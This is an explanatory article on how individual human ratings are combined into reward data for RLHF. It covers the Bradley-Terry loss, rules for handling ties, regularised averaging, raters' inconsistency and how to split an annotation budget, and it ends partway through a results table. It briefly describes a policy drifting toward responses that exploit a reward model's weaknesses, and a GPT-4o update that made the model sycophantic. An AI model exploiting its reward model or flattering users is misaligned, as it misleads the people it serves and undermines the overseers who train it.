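# Combining individual human ratings into reward data on a limited annotation budget: averaging and learned aggregation

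## How human ratings become reward data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story holds a reader's interest. Careful judgments are expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose how many answers to have judged, how many people should judge each one, and how to combine several judgments of the same answers into the single number used in training.

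Most developers in effect average the ratings, which treats raters as interchangeable. Learned aggregation is any method that uses data to decide how each person's judgment should count, for instance by detecting that one rater is consistently harsh. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, but they used survey questions about social attitudes and did not train a reward model, the part of RLHF that is trained on the ratings. Their paper also describes what developers do with ratings.

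An item is one thing to rate, usually a prompt with two responses to compare. A rater is a person who gives ratings, also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker in papers.

### From a rating to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it on good answers written by people. This second step is limited because good examples are expensive and many desirable properties, such as tone, safety and creativity, have no single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next step uses comparisons.

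The developer has the model write two responses, A and B, to a prompt. A rater reads both and compares them on a scale. On a five-point scale, +2 might mean that A is much better, +1 that A is slightly better, 0 that the two are about equal, −1 that B is slightly better, and −2 that B is much better. The developer collects many ratings and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, r, for a prompt and a response.

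Raters supply comparisons and the reward model outputs scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. If A scores one point higher, it is 0.73, and at three points higher it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. To fit the model, the developer adjusts its parameters to maximize the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

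Training of the language model itself comes last. The developer adjusts it to produce responses with high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of fine-tuning:

average reward − τ × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model is imperfect, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty limits that damage but cannot fix a reward model fitted to poor data.

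Some developers now skip the separate reward model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that Meta, for Llama 3, and Alibaba, for Qwen2, had adopted direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Someone still has to decide which response in each pair counts as preferred, so the problem of combining ratings is the same.

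### What the training loss does with a graded score

Kagrecha and colleagues went through the major published pipelines of 2020 to 2024 and made three observations about them.

Raters give graded scores. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant used an eight-point scale, from −4 to +4 with no zero. OpenAI's projects on summarisation (2020) and on answering questions with a web browser (2021), and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, used scales with a neutral point and at least two grades on each side.

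The developers then cut these scores down to two categories, A better or B better, or to three if they kept ties.

The last observation is less obvious. Nobody in these pipelines explicitly computes an average over raters. The developers simply train a network on the coarse labels, and the training behaves as if they had averaged them. The reason lies in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a target p and a prediction q, both between 0 and 1, the binary log loss is

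ℓ(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Here q is σ(r(A) − r(B)), the reward model's probability that A wins. Suppose five raters vote on one item, with 1 for A and 0 for B. Because ℓ is linear in p, the five losses add up to five times the loss at the average vote, and the prediction that minimises the total is that average. Training on the votes one at a time therefore moves the reward model toward the same prediction as training once on the share of raters who chose A. This target, the number between 0 and 1 that the reward model has to match for a pair of responses, is the preference signal.

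The pipelines differ in how they count votes, and Kagrecha and colleagues sort them into two families. In one, the developer picks a threshold y of zero or more. Let N₊ be the number of raters whose score is above y, and N₋ the number whose score is below −y. Then

signal = N₊ / (N₊ + N₋), and loss = ℓ(signal, σ(r(A) − r(B)))

If nobody's score passes the threshold in either direction, the item contributes nothing. With y = 0 the rule discards ties, and with a higher y it discards weak preferences as well. Kagrecha and colleagues place the summarisation project, Anthropic's 2022 work and both Llama models here. OpenAI's web-browsing project used the other family, which keeps ties and splits them evenly. With N₊ now counting every score above zero, N₀ the number of ties and n the number of raters,

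signal = (N₊ + ½N₀) / n, with the same loss ℓ

The table shows how much the choice can matter when five raters give +2, +1, 0, −1 and +2. Its last column gives the reward difference, log(p / (1 − p)), that reproduces each signal p exactly under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Rule | Calculation | Preference signal | Matching reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties (y = 0) | 3 / (3 + 1) | 0.75 | 1.10 |
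| Count a tie as half a vote | (3 + 0.5) / 5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Drop ties and the weakest preferences (y = 1) | 2 / (2 + 0) | 1.00 | no finite value |

The gap between 0.75 and 0.70 is modest, but in the bottom row a panel with one dissenter and one undecided member becomes unanimous. Anthropic's 2022 team filtered in this way. Chalkidis quotes them as keeping only preferences stronger than the weakest available and saying "we treat all comparisons in our dataset as binary and of equal weight".

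None of the three calculations distinguishes a +2 from a higher score, and the top two would come out the same if both +2 ratings had been +1. How much information this loses depends on the scale. The calculations also don't account for who gave which rating. A rater who often gives +2 has the same influence as one who almost always gives 0, whenever their ratings fall on the same side of zero.

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work obtained the same kind of data from rankings. According to Chalkidis, about 40 contractors scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. The developers broke each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but they all reflect one person's habits on one prompt. Chalkidis found no mention of the 1-to-7 scores being used to train the reward model.

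Some developers do use the strength of raters' preferences. Meta asked raters of Llama 2 responses to choose between four strengths, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". As Chalkidis records, Meta put the strength into the loss as a margin, so that the reward model had to separate two responses further when raters saw a larger difference. Kagrecha and colleagues list Llama 2 with the pipelines that discard strength, which seems too simple. More recently, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained reward models with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives more weight to items where the preference is stronger. They cite their own earlier work, in which this loss beat both the plain loss and the margin. Neither Meta's loss nor NVIDIA's uses the rater's identity, which most learned aggregation depends on.

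### Regularised averaging

A share computed from four or five ratings is a shaky estimate of what a whole population would answer. The simple repair is to pull it part of the way towards a prior, meaning the distribution of ratings one would have expected before seeing any for this item. Kagrecha and colleagues call this regularised averaging and use it as the method that learned aggregation has to beat. For each point y on the scale,

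Q(y) = γQ₀(y) + (1 − γ) × (share of the ratings at or below y)

Q(y) is the estimated share of the population that would give a rating of y or lower, and Q₀(y) is the prior's value for that share. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the prior. At γ = 0 the formula returns the raw ratings, and at γ = 1 the ratings have no effect.

Take four raters who give −2, −1, 0 and 2, with γ = 0.2 and a prior that puts half the population at or below zero, so Q₀(0) = 0.5. Three of the four ratings are at or below zero, which makes the observed share 0.75. The estimate is

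Q(0) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7

So an estimated 30% of the population would prefer response A, compared with 25% of the actual raters. Calculating a preference signal also requires the share of ties, which depends on one more value of the prior, Q₀(−1). If Q₀(−1) = 0.4, then Q(−1) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48, so an estimated 48% would prefer response B and the remaining 22% would rate the two as tied. Dropping the ties gives a signal of 0.30 / 0.78, or about 0.38, compared with 0.33 from the raw ratings. Counting each tie as half a preference for A gives 0.41, compared with 0.375 from the raw ratings. Both signals are slightly closer than the raw ones to the prior's signal, which is about 0.55.

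For Q₀, Kagrecha and colleagues took the distribution of ratings from a reference panel (separate raters whose ratings serve as the target) and averaged it over all the items. For γ, they tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and kept the best one for each number of raters. Their baseline therefore also used some information from the reference panel, which makes it fairly hard to beat.

The signals in the published pipelines are plain shares with no such prior, which is equivalent to γ = 0. Kagrecha and colleagues nevertheless reject γ = 0 as a straw man baseline, because reward models are almost always regularised during training. Developers use weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every quirk of its data.

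If an item has two ratings, both for A, the raw signal is 1.0. No finite difference in reward reproduces that signal, so an unrestrained reward model's two scores would keep moving apart throughout training. Weight decay and early stopping keep the difference finite, which leaves the fitted probability below 1. Regularised averaging has a similar effect, but it changes the target before training. With γ = 0.2 and a prior signal of 0.5, the target becomes 0.9, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2.

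There is a more formal version of the same argument. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, treat the fitting of a reward model as a search for the parameters that are most probable given the ratings. By Bayes' rule this means maximising

log P(ratings | parameters) + log P(parameters)

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the left-hand term. The right-hand term is a prior over parameters, which in practice comes from regularisation. Weight decay, for example, is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero for every parameter. An ordinarily trained reward model therefore already has a prior, so a baseline without one would be weaker than the models developers actually train.

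The substitution is still only approximate. Regularised averaging pulls every item with the same number of ratings towards the same distribution by the same fraction. Weight decay acts on parameters that all items share, so its effect on one item depends on what the network has learned from similar prompts. A reward model can therefore use the ratings of similar items to correct an unrepresentative set, which regularised averaging cannot do because it has no access to the text. The survey experiment does not show how much of the advantage of learned aggregation would remain once a reward model had done its own smoothing.

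### What developers disclose about their ratings

The pipelines described so far are old, and little is documented about those used since then for the large commercial models. Chalkidis assessed the documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen against ten questions, grading the answers from 0 (nothing available) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only the documentation for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama contained high-quality information. For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found nothing on how the companies hired, selected or prepared their raters. The 2025 documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not mention how the companies use human preference data, or whether they still use any. The ten questions do not cover how many raters judged each item or whether rater identities were kept, which are two of the most important facts for aggregation.

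Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found the same trend more broadly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The averages are not strictly comparable because they rewrote the indicators and changed the list of companies between the two editions.

Documents from 2026 add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a short section on crowd workers. It lists "preference selection" among their tasks and covers pay and working conditions, but gives no rating scale, number of raters per item or policy on keeping raters' identities. OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 says the training data includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could include ratings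 but does not describe them. OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra, prepared under the EU's AI Act, is similarly general and lists "human-generated text" as one of several sources.

OpenAI gave one of the more specific disclosures after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and that this may have been one of several contributing changes. These clicks are binary from the start, so no finer grades are lost when they become reward data. There are also usually no ratings from several people to combine, because the clicks normally come only from the user in the conversation.

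It is uncertain why the companies have gone quiet. Chalkidis suggests secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and agents, and growing reliance on AI-generated feedback. Greater reliance on AI feedback could mean that human ratings matter less than they did. However, Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025.

Public datasets and research papers are far more informative, and their practices vary widely. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per item from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, on a six-point scale with no tie option. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the item if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. They released items that rounded to zero but did not use them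 to train reward models. Suppose three raters favour one response with scores of 2, 2 and 1, while two favour the other with scores of 1 and 3. The procedure drops the two dissenting ratings and averages the rest to 1.67, so the item enters training as a clear preference of strength 2, although only 0.60 of the raters favoured that response. Wang and colleagues report an agreement statistic of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to the filtering. The statistic covers only the ratings they kept, so it is weak evidence of how far the original raters agreed.

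For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared pairs of long research reports. At least three raters judged each pair, they could not declare a tie, and the majority vote became the label. The guidelines suggest 10 to 15 minutes per judgment, so each label takes at least half an hour of rater time. A vote of two to one produces the same label as three to nothing, so the label doesn't show how close the vote was.

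Elsewhere a single rating per item appears to be normal. The public dataset MultiPref has four ratings for each of its 10,461 items, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on this dataset but deliberately kept only one of the four ratings per item, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". This is the researchers' judgment, not a survey of companies, but it fits the little that companies have published.

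A single rating is weak evidence even of the rater's own preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared responses on a five-point scale. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, and the researchers used only the "much better" judgments when they tested models. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between raters would remain even if one person gave every rating.

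Rater identities are the hardest information to find here. MultiPref must retain some form of them, because *ResponseRank* groups its ratings by person. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for routinely collecting details about raters, so that a developer can balance who rates what or reweight the results afterwards to match a population. Averaging doesn't require rater identifiers, but most forms of learned aggregation need at least a stable identifier for each rater. A developer who deletes the identifiers after taking the majority vote cannot apply those methods to the same ratings later.

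## Deciding what the combined rating should estimate

One way of combining ratings is better than another only if it gets closer to some target. Suppose ten raters choose between responses A and B, and seven choose A. The right preference signal could be 0.97, 0.7 or 0, depending on what the developer wants to know.

The developer may believe that one response is right, for example because the other gives a dangerous drug dose. The target is then a hidden correct answer, and the votes are evidence about it. If each rater independently picks the right response 70% of the time, and both responses were equally likely to be right beforehand, a 7–3 vote for A makes the odds that A is right (0.7 / 0.3)^(7 − 3), or about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97.

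A developer who wants to know how opinion divides in a population would instead estimate the share of that population who would choose A. If the ten raters are a fair sample, the natural estimate is 0.7. With 70 votes for A and 30 against, the estimate would still be 0.7 but more precise, whereas the probability that A is the correct answer would be almost exactly 1.

The target can also be the developer's own standard, such as a house style. The raters then stand in for staff who don't have time to judge every item, and the raters' votes matter only as predictions of what the staff would say. If the staff prefer B, the signal should be 0.

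Kagrecha and colleagues scored their methods against a reference panel, so they were estimating the population share. Many older methods for weighting raters instead assume a hidden correct answer and try to recover it. Success at estimating the population share is weak evidence that a method will recover a correct answer, and the reverse is also true.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, approaches the choice through the role raters play. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgment to new cases, and the developer can overrule them freely. Under the evidence model, they give the developer new information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, and the developer has agreed to accept their decision.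 The table lists Coyne's recommendations and adds the matching targets.

| Model | Target | Whom to recruit | What to train on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Developer's own standard | People who judge as the developer would | Usually one verdict | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | Hidden correct answer | People with relevant knowledge | Usually one verdict | Is this medication dose correct? |
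| Evidence about opinion | Population share | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | The share | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
| Authority | Decision of a representative panel | A random, representative sample | Unsettled: share or majority verdict | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

Authority is the hardest to match to one of the three targets. The panel's legitimacy depends on its resembling the population, so the population share is the obvious target, but Coyne notes that disagreements are usually settled by majority rule. Majority rule turns a share of 0.7 into 1, which is normal in a vote but would be a mistake in an opinion poll.

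OpenAI's InstructGPT team was unusually clear about its target, writing in a passage Coyne quotes that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team also used 75% agreement with its own judgments as a soft cut-off when hiring raters. That cut-off makes sense under the extension model, but it would badly bias an estimate of the population share by removing dissenters before they had rated anything. Anthropic's 2022 team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence, although the description seems to fit evidence about opinion as well as evidence about facts.

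Raters may not know which question they are answering. InstructGPT's raters were told to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which one person could read as a request for a personal opinion and another as a question about company policy. A 7 to 3 split could then mix answers to two questions, and no aggregation method could fix that. Coyne proposes collecting ratings separately for each quality and using a suitable model for each. On a fixed budget, this leaves fewer ratings for each quality.

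Coyne's distinction between a verdict and a share matters most to developers who combine votes before training. Developers who train on each vote separately will get something close to the share even if they want a verdict, because the log loss averages the votes.

### Careless raters or a real minority

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the share of the population that prefers A, and doubts the three raters who chose B. Giving each of them a weight w between 0 and 1 makes the signal 7 / (7 + 3w). If they clicked without reading, and everyone who reads the responses prefers A, the true share is 1. If they really prefer B, as 30% of the population does, it is 0.7.

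| Weight on the three | Signal | Error if they were careless | Error if they hold a minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

The ten votes alone don't show which column applies. Ratings on other items would help if careless raters clicked at random, because they would then disagree with each other as well as with the majority, while members of a real minority tend to agree among themselves. But careless raters don't seem to click at random.

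*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets that record which raters the original researchers had classed as spammers. In the first, 19 of the 123 raters judging the safety of conversations were spammers. In the second, a survey of crowdworkers, 40 of 207 were. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The detectable ones gave nearly the same answer every time, and a rater who always gives the most popular answer often agrees with others. The filters therefore tended to remove dissenters. They worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, far fewer than the 15–19% who were spammers. Once they removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. Some of the original spam labels could be wrong, and the results come from just two datasets, the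 only ones that met the study's requirements out of 22 considered.

A rater who gives nearly every response the same score may be applying a sincere standard, even if they appear to be rushing. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. For "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", one psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 out of 5. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did so. Another psychiatrist thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives those 163 responses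 a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

Information about the raters can help where ratings alone cannot. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that takes each rater's group as an input and estimates a separate correct label for each group. In a simulation, each of 500 items received five ratings from a pool of 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume one correct answer increasingly missed the minority's label, while NUTMEG recovered most of these labels. Its estimates of how often each rater was careless also correlated better with the truth (0.81, against 0.58 for a standard method). However, the simulation gave every member of a group the same true opinion, as NUTMEG assumes. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and the developer has to know in advance which groupings matter.

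### Whether the ratings are preferences at all

A rater can read both responses carefully and still have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often enough that developers should test for it before deciding how to aggregate ratings. They draw on survey research, particularly Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

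Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a scale the rater misunderstood. The rest are genuine preferences. They would exclude or discount non-attitudes, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences and artefacts, and aggregate only the genuine preferences.

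Their diagnostics check whether a rater is consistent when that is reasonable to expect. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or compare the rater's answers on several items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

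Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks they could to two existing datasets. The first, *PRISM*, contains ratings from 1,500 people, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and used a slider to score responses from up to four models, without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100. The second is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

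In *PRISM*, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are. *PRISM* participants also saw responses next to competing ones, and a dull greeting may deserve a higher score when it appears beside a worse one.

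*PluriHarms* compared scores for three pairs of prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The raters as a group may not have considered the prompts equivalent, since their average scores for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65.

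Their broader estimates are less convincing. They count 240 of 673 comparisons in *PluriHarms*, or 36%, as inconsistent because the scores were at least 15 points apart. But these comparisons include four pairs in which they themselves consider one prompt more harmful than the other. Going by the definitions in their appendix, the rater correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score in more than 100 of the 240. The corresponding figure for the median *PRISM* rater, 56%, probably has a similar problem. It is close to the rate in an appendix that counts about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts, and many of those pairs are presumably different responses to one prompt.

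### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of *PluriHarms* prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The measure of inconsistency behind it is not a test of repeated answers. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

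inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

where the random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A low value means that the rater scores all prompts on a theme alike. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so scoring them alike is not obviously a virtue. Suppose a theme has five prompts, running from mild to severe, and the random sets have an average variance of 800. A rater who scores the five at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has an inconsistency of 1, the value that Ghafouri and colleagues associate with weak or absent preferences. A rater who scores them at 80, 85, 80, 85 and 80 has an inconsistency below 0.01, despite barely distinguishing between mild and severe.

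The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, keeping only the consistent half moves the mean by about 6.6 points. In the appendix, majority labels from random samples of five raters flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the samples came only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, although no developer would apply both filters. There was also no comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would probably have flipped some labels too, because the dataset has many borderline prompts.

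A shift of 6.6 points is still large enough to matter, and it raises the question of whether the inconsistent raters hold different views. The correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65, so the filter mostly removes raters who give lower harm ratings. These raters may be more permissive or less careful. Random clicking on this scale averages about 50, which would look permissive if attentive raters average more than that. The harmless prompts could separate the two explanations, since permissive raters should score them low and careless raters should score them too high.

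Demographic balancing would not fix the problem, because raters' traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. The remaining raters could match the population on age, sex and politics and still be stricter than it is. Li and colleagues found that traits also explained little of the variance in the harm ratings, about 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits. Removing raters for inconsistency therefore looks risky for a developer who wants the population share. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

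### Choice blindness and unstable answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their answers are switched. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

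This is less damaging to preference data than it sounds, because the swap came after the choice and the experiment did not test whether people would choose the same response again. Wu also found that 34.5% of the justifications described the response the participant had originally chosen, while 21% described the substitute. Most of the others were too vague to trace. Many participants evidently remembered something of their reasons, and in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses. The result is more a warning about quality checks that ask raters to confirm or explain their labels, since people will readily defend a choice they never made. It also weakens interview evidence like the psychiatrist's, although a developer could check the psychiatrist's stated standard against the responses.

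Repeating the comparison is a more direct test, but a single repetition cannot distinguish noisy preferences from a mix of stable and random answers. The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would happen if every rater had a real leaning and expressed it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or if 64% of the answers were coin flips and the rest were completely stable. The first possibility is compatible with ordinary models of noisy preferences, while the second is much closer to what Ghafouri and colleagues fear.

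In both cases averaging has a bias that more raters cannot remove. If 70% of a population leans towards A and everyone expresses their leaning 80% of the time, the expected share of votes for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A developer who knew the 80% figure could recover the 70% without excluding any raters. But this correction works only if both groups are equally noisy, and the link between inconsistency and permissive ratings in *PluriHarms* is a reason to doubt that they are.

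Measuring the noise requires extra ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, five people give 2,000 ratings each at 50 cents a rating, and 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The overhead is much higher when the work is split among many people who each rate only a few items. A rater with 100 items would need at least 15 repeats, or 15% extra.

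## Dividing the budget between more items and more raters per item

A developer who can afford 10,000 ratings could collect one on each of 10,000 items, or ten on each of 1,000. For any single item, ten ratings are clearly better than one. If a share p of the population prefers response A and m randomly chosen people vote, the share of votes for A is correct on average and has a variance of

p(1 − p) / m

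For p = 0.7, the variance is 0.21 with one rating and 0.021 with ten, so the typical error, its square root, falls from 0.46 to 0.14.

However, developers fit a reward model to all the items together, so errors on different items can cancel out. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter response to every prompt of a certain kind. One vote on each of a thousand such prompts measures that 70% as precisely as a thousand votes on one prompt. Spreading the votes out also covers far more prompts, which matters if the preference for brevity varies between them.

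### The best number of ratings per item

Suppose the developer wants to estimate something that all items have in common, such as how much people value brevity. Each item gives a slightly wrong answer for two reasons: the item is unusual in some way, which adds an error with variance a, and each rating is noisy, with variance b. Averaging m ratings divides the rater noise by m but does nothing about the item's own peculiarity. With N items the variance of the overall estimate is

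(a + b/m) / N

Let one rating cost 1 unit and a new item cost c units before anyone rates it. A budget of B units then buys N = B / (c + m) items, and the variance becomes

(a + b/m)(c + m) / B = (ac + b + am + bc/m) / B

Only the last two terms inside the bracket depend on m. As m grows, am rises and bc/m falls, and their sum is smallest when a = bc/m², which gives

m = √(cb/a)

If a new item costs as much as four ratings (c = 4) and b = a, two ratings per item is best. If raters are noisier, so that b = 4a, four is best. The table gives the variance for several choices, in units of a/B.

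| Ratings per item | c = 4, b = a | c = 4, b = 4a | c = 0, b = a | c = 0, b = 4a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 19.6 | 11 | 14 |

When new items cost nothing, the variance is (am + b) / B, which increases with m, so one rating per item is best however noisy the raters are. Rater noise contributes b/B whatever the value of m, but a larger m leaves fewer distinct items. When c = 4, a small error in choosing m adds little variance. With b = a, for example, collecting four ratings per item instead of the optimal two raises the variance by only 11%.

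The value of c is close to zero for developers who already have prompts and a model to write the responses, and higher if specialists write the prompts. Raters' reading time does not count towards c, because each new rater has to read the responses again.

Published agreement rates can be used to estimate b/a roughly. Suppose the developer randomises which response is labelled A, so that half of all votes go to A and a single vote has a total variance of 0.25. Two raters of the same item disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so b is half the average disagreement rate, and a is the rest of the 0.25. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates from earlier studies, which were 73–77% for summaries, 63% for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. At 75% agreement b equals a, and at 60% b is four times a, so the two examples in the table cover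 most of this range. The true ratio for reward modelling is probably higher, because a reward model can predict some of the variation between items from their text, which reduces a. This strengthens the case for repeated ratings when new items are expensive.

The formula holds only if all errors are independent, a and b are the same for every item, and the overall error shrinks in proportion to the number of items, as it does for a simple average. A large neural network's error may not shrink this way. The formula also leaves out any mistake that all raters share, which adding items or raters would not remove.

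Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a related result about evaluation in *Don't Label Twice*. To find the more accurate of two binary classifiers with a fixed number of noisy labels, it is best to label as many samples as possible once each. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of a misleading average shrinks as the number of samples grows.

Suppose the better classifier is right in 60% of the cases where the classifiers disagree, and each label is correct 70% of the time. A single label then agrees with the better classifier in 54% of these cases. A majority of three labels is correct 78% of the time and agrees with the better classifier in 56%. With 300 labels, the developer can label 300 of these cases once each or 100 of them three times each. The developer would identify the better classifier about 92% of the time with 300 cases and about 87% of the time with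 100.

Some evidence favours more raters per item when labels are noisy. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained classifiers to compare poker hands and to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with controlled amounts of label noise. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more important than labelling new ones, because the classifiers deteriorated once too many labels were wrong. One plausible reason is that a flexible network can memorise wrong labels, whereas a simple average would cancel them out. Reward models are also flexible networks, so the algebra alone cannot determine the best split for them.

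### Ten labels on 5,000 prompts or one label on 50,000

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two allocations on preference data in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained language models to read two responses and state the probability that a population would prefer the second. Such a judge serves much the same purpose as a reward model, but it outputs the preference probability directly instead of scoring each response.

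One set of judges learned from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, through supervised training on the share of the ten votes. The other set learned from 50,000 prompts with one label each. A single vote provides no share to copy, so here Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The judge states a probability p and receives a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the vote went to the second response and 0 otherwise. If 70% of the population prefers the second response, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.70. The judge can therefore learn the share from votes that are all 0 or 1. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily.

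They tested the judges on 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each. The table shows the mean squared error between the stated probability and the share of the ten votes.

| Method | Training labels | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 |
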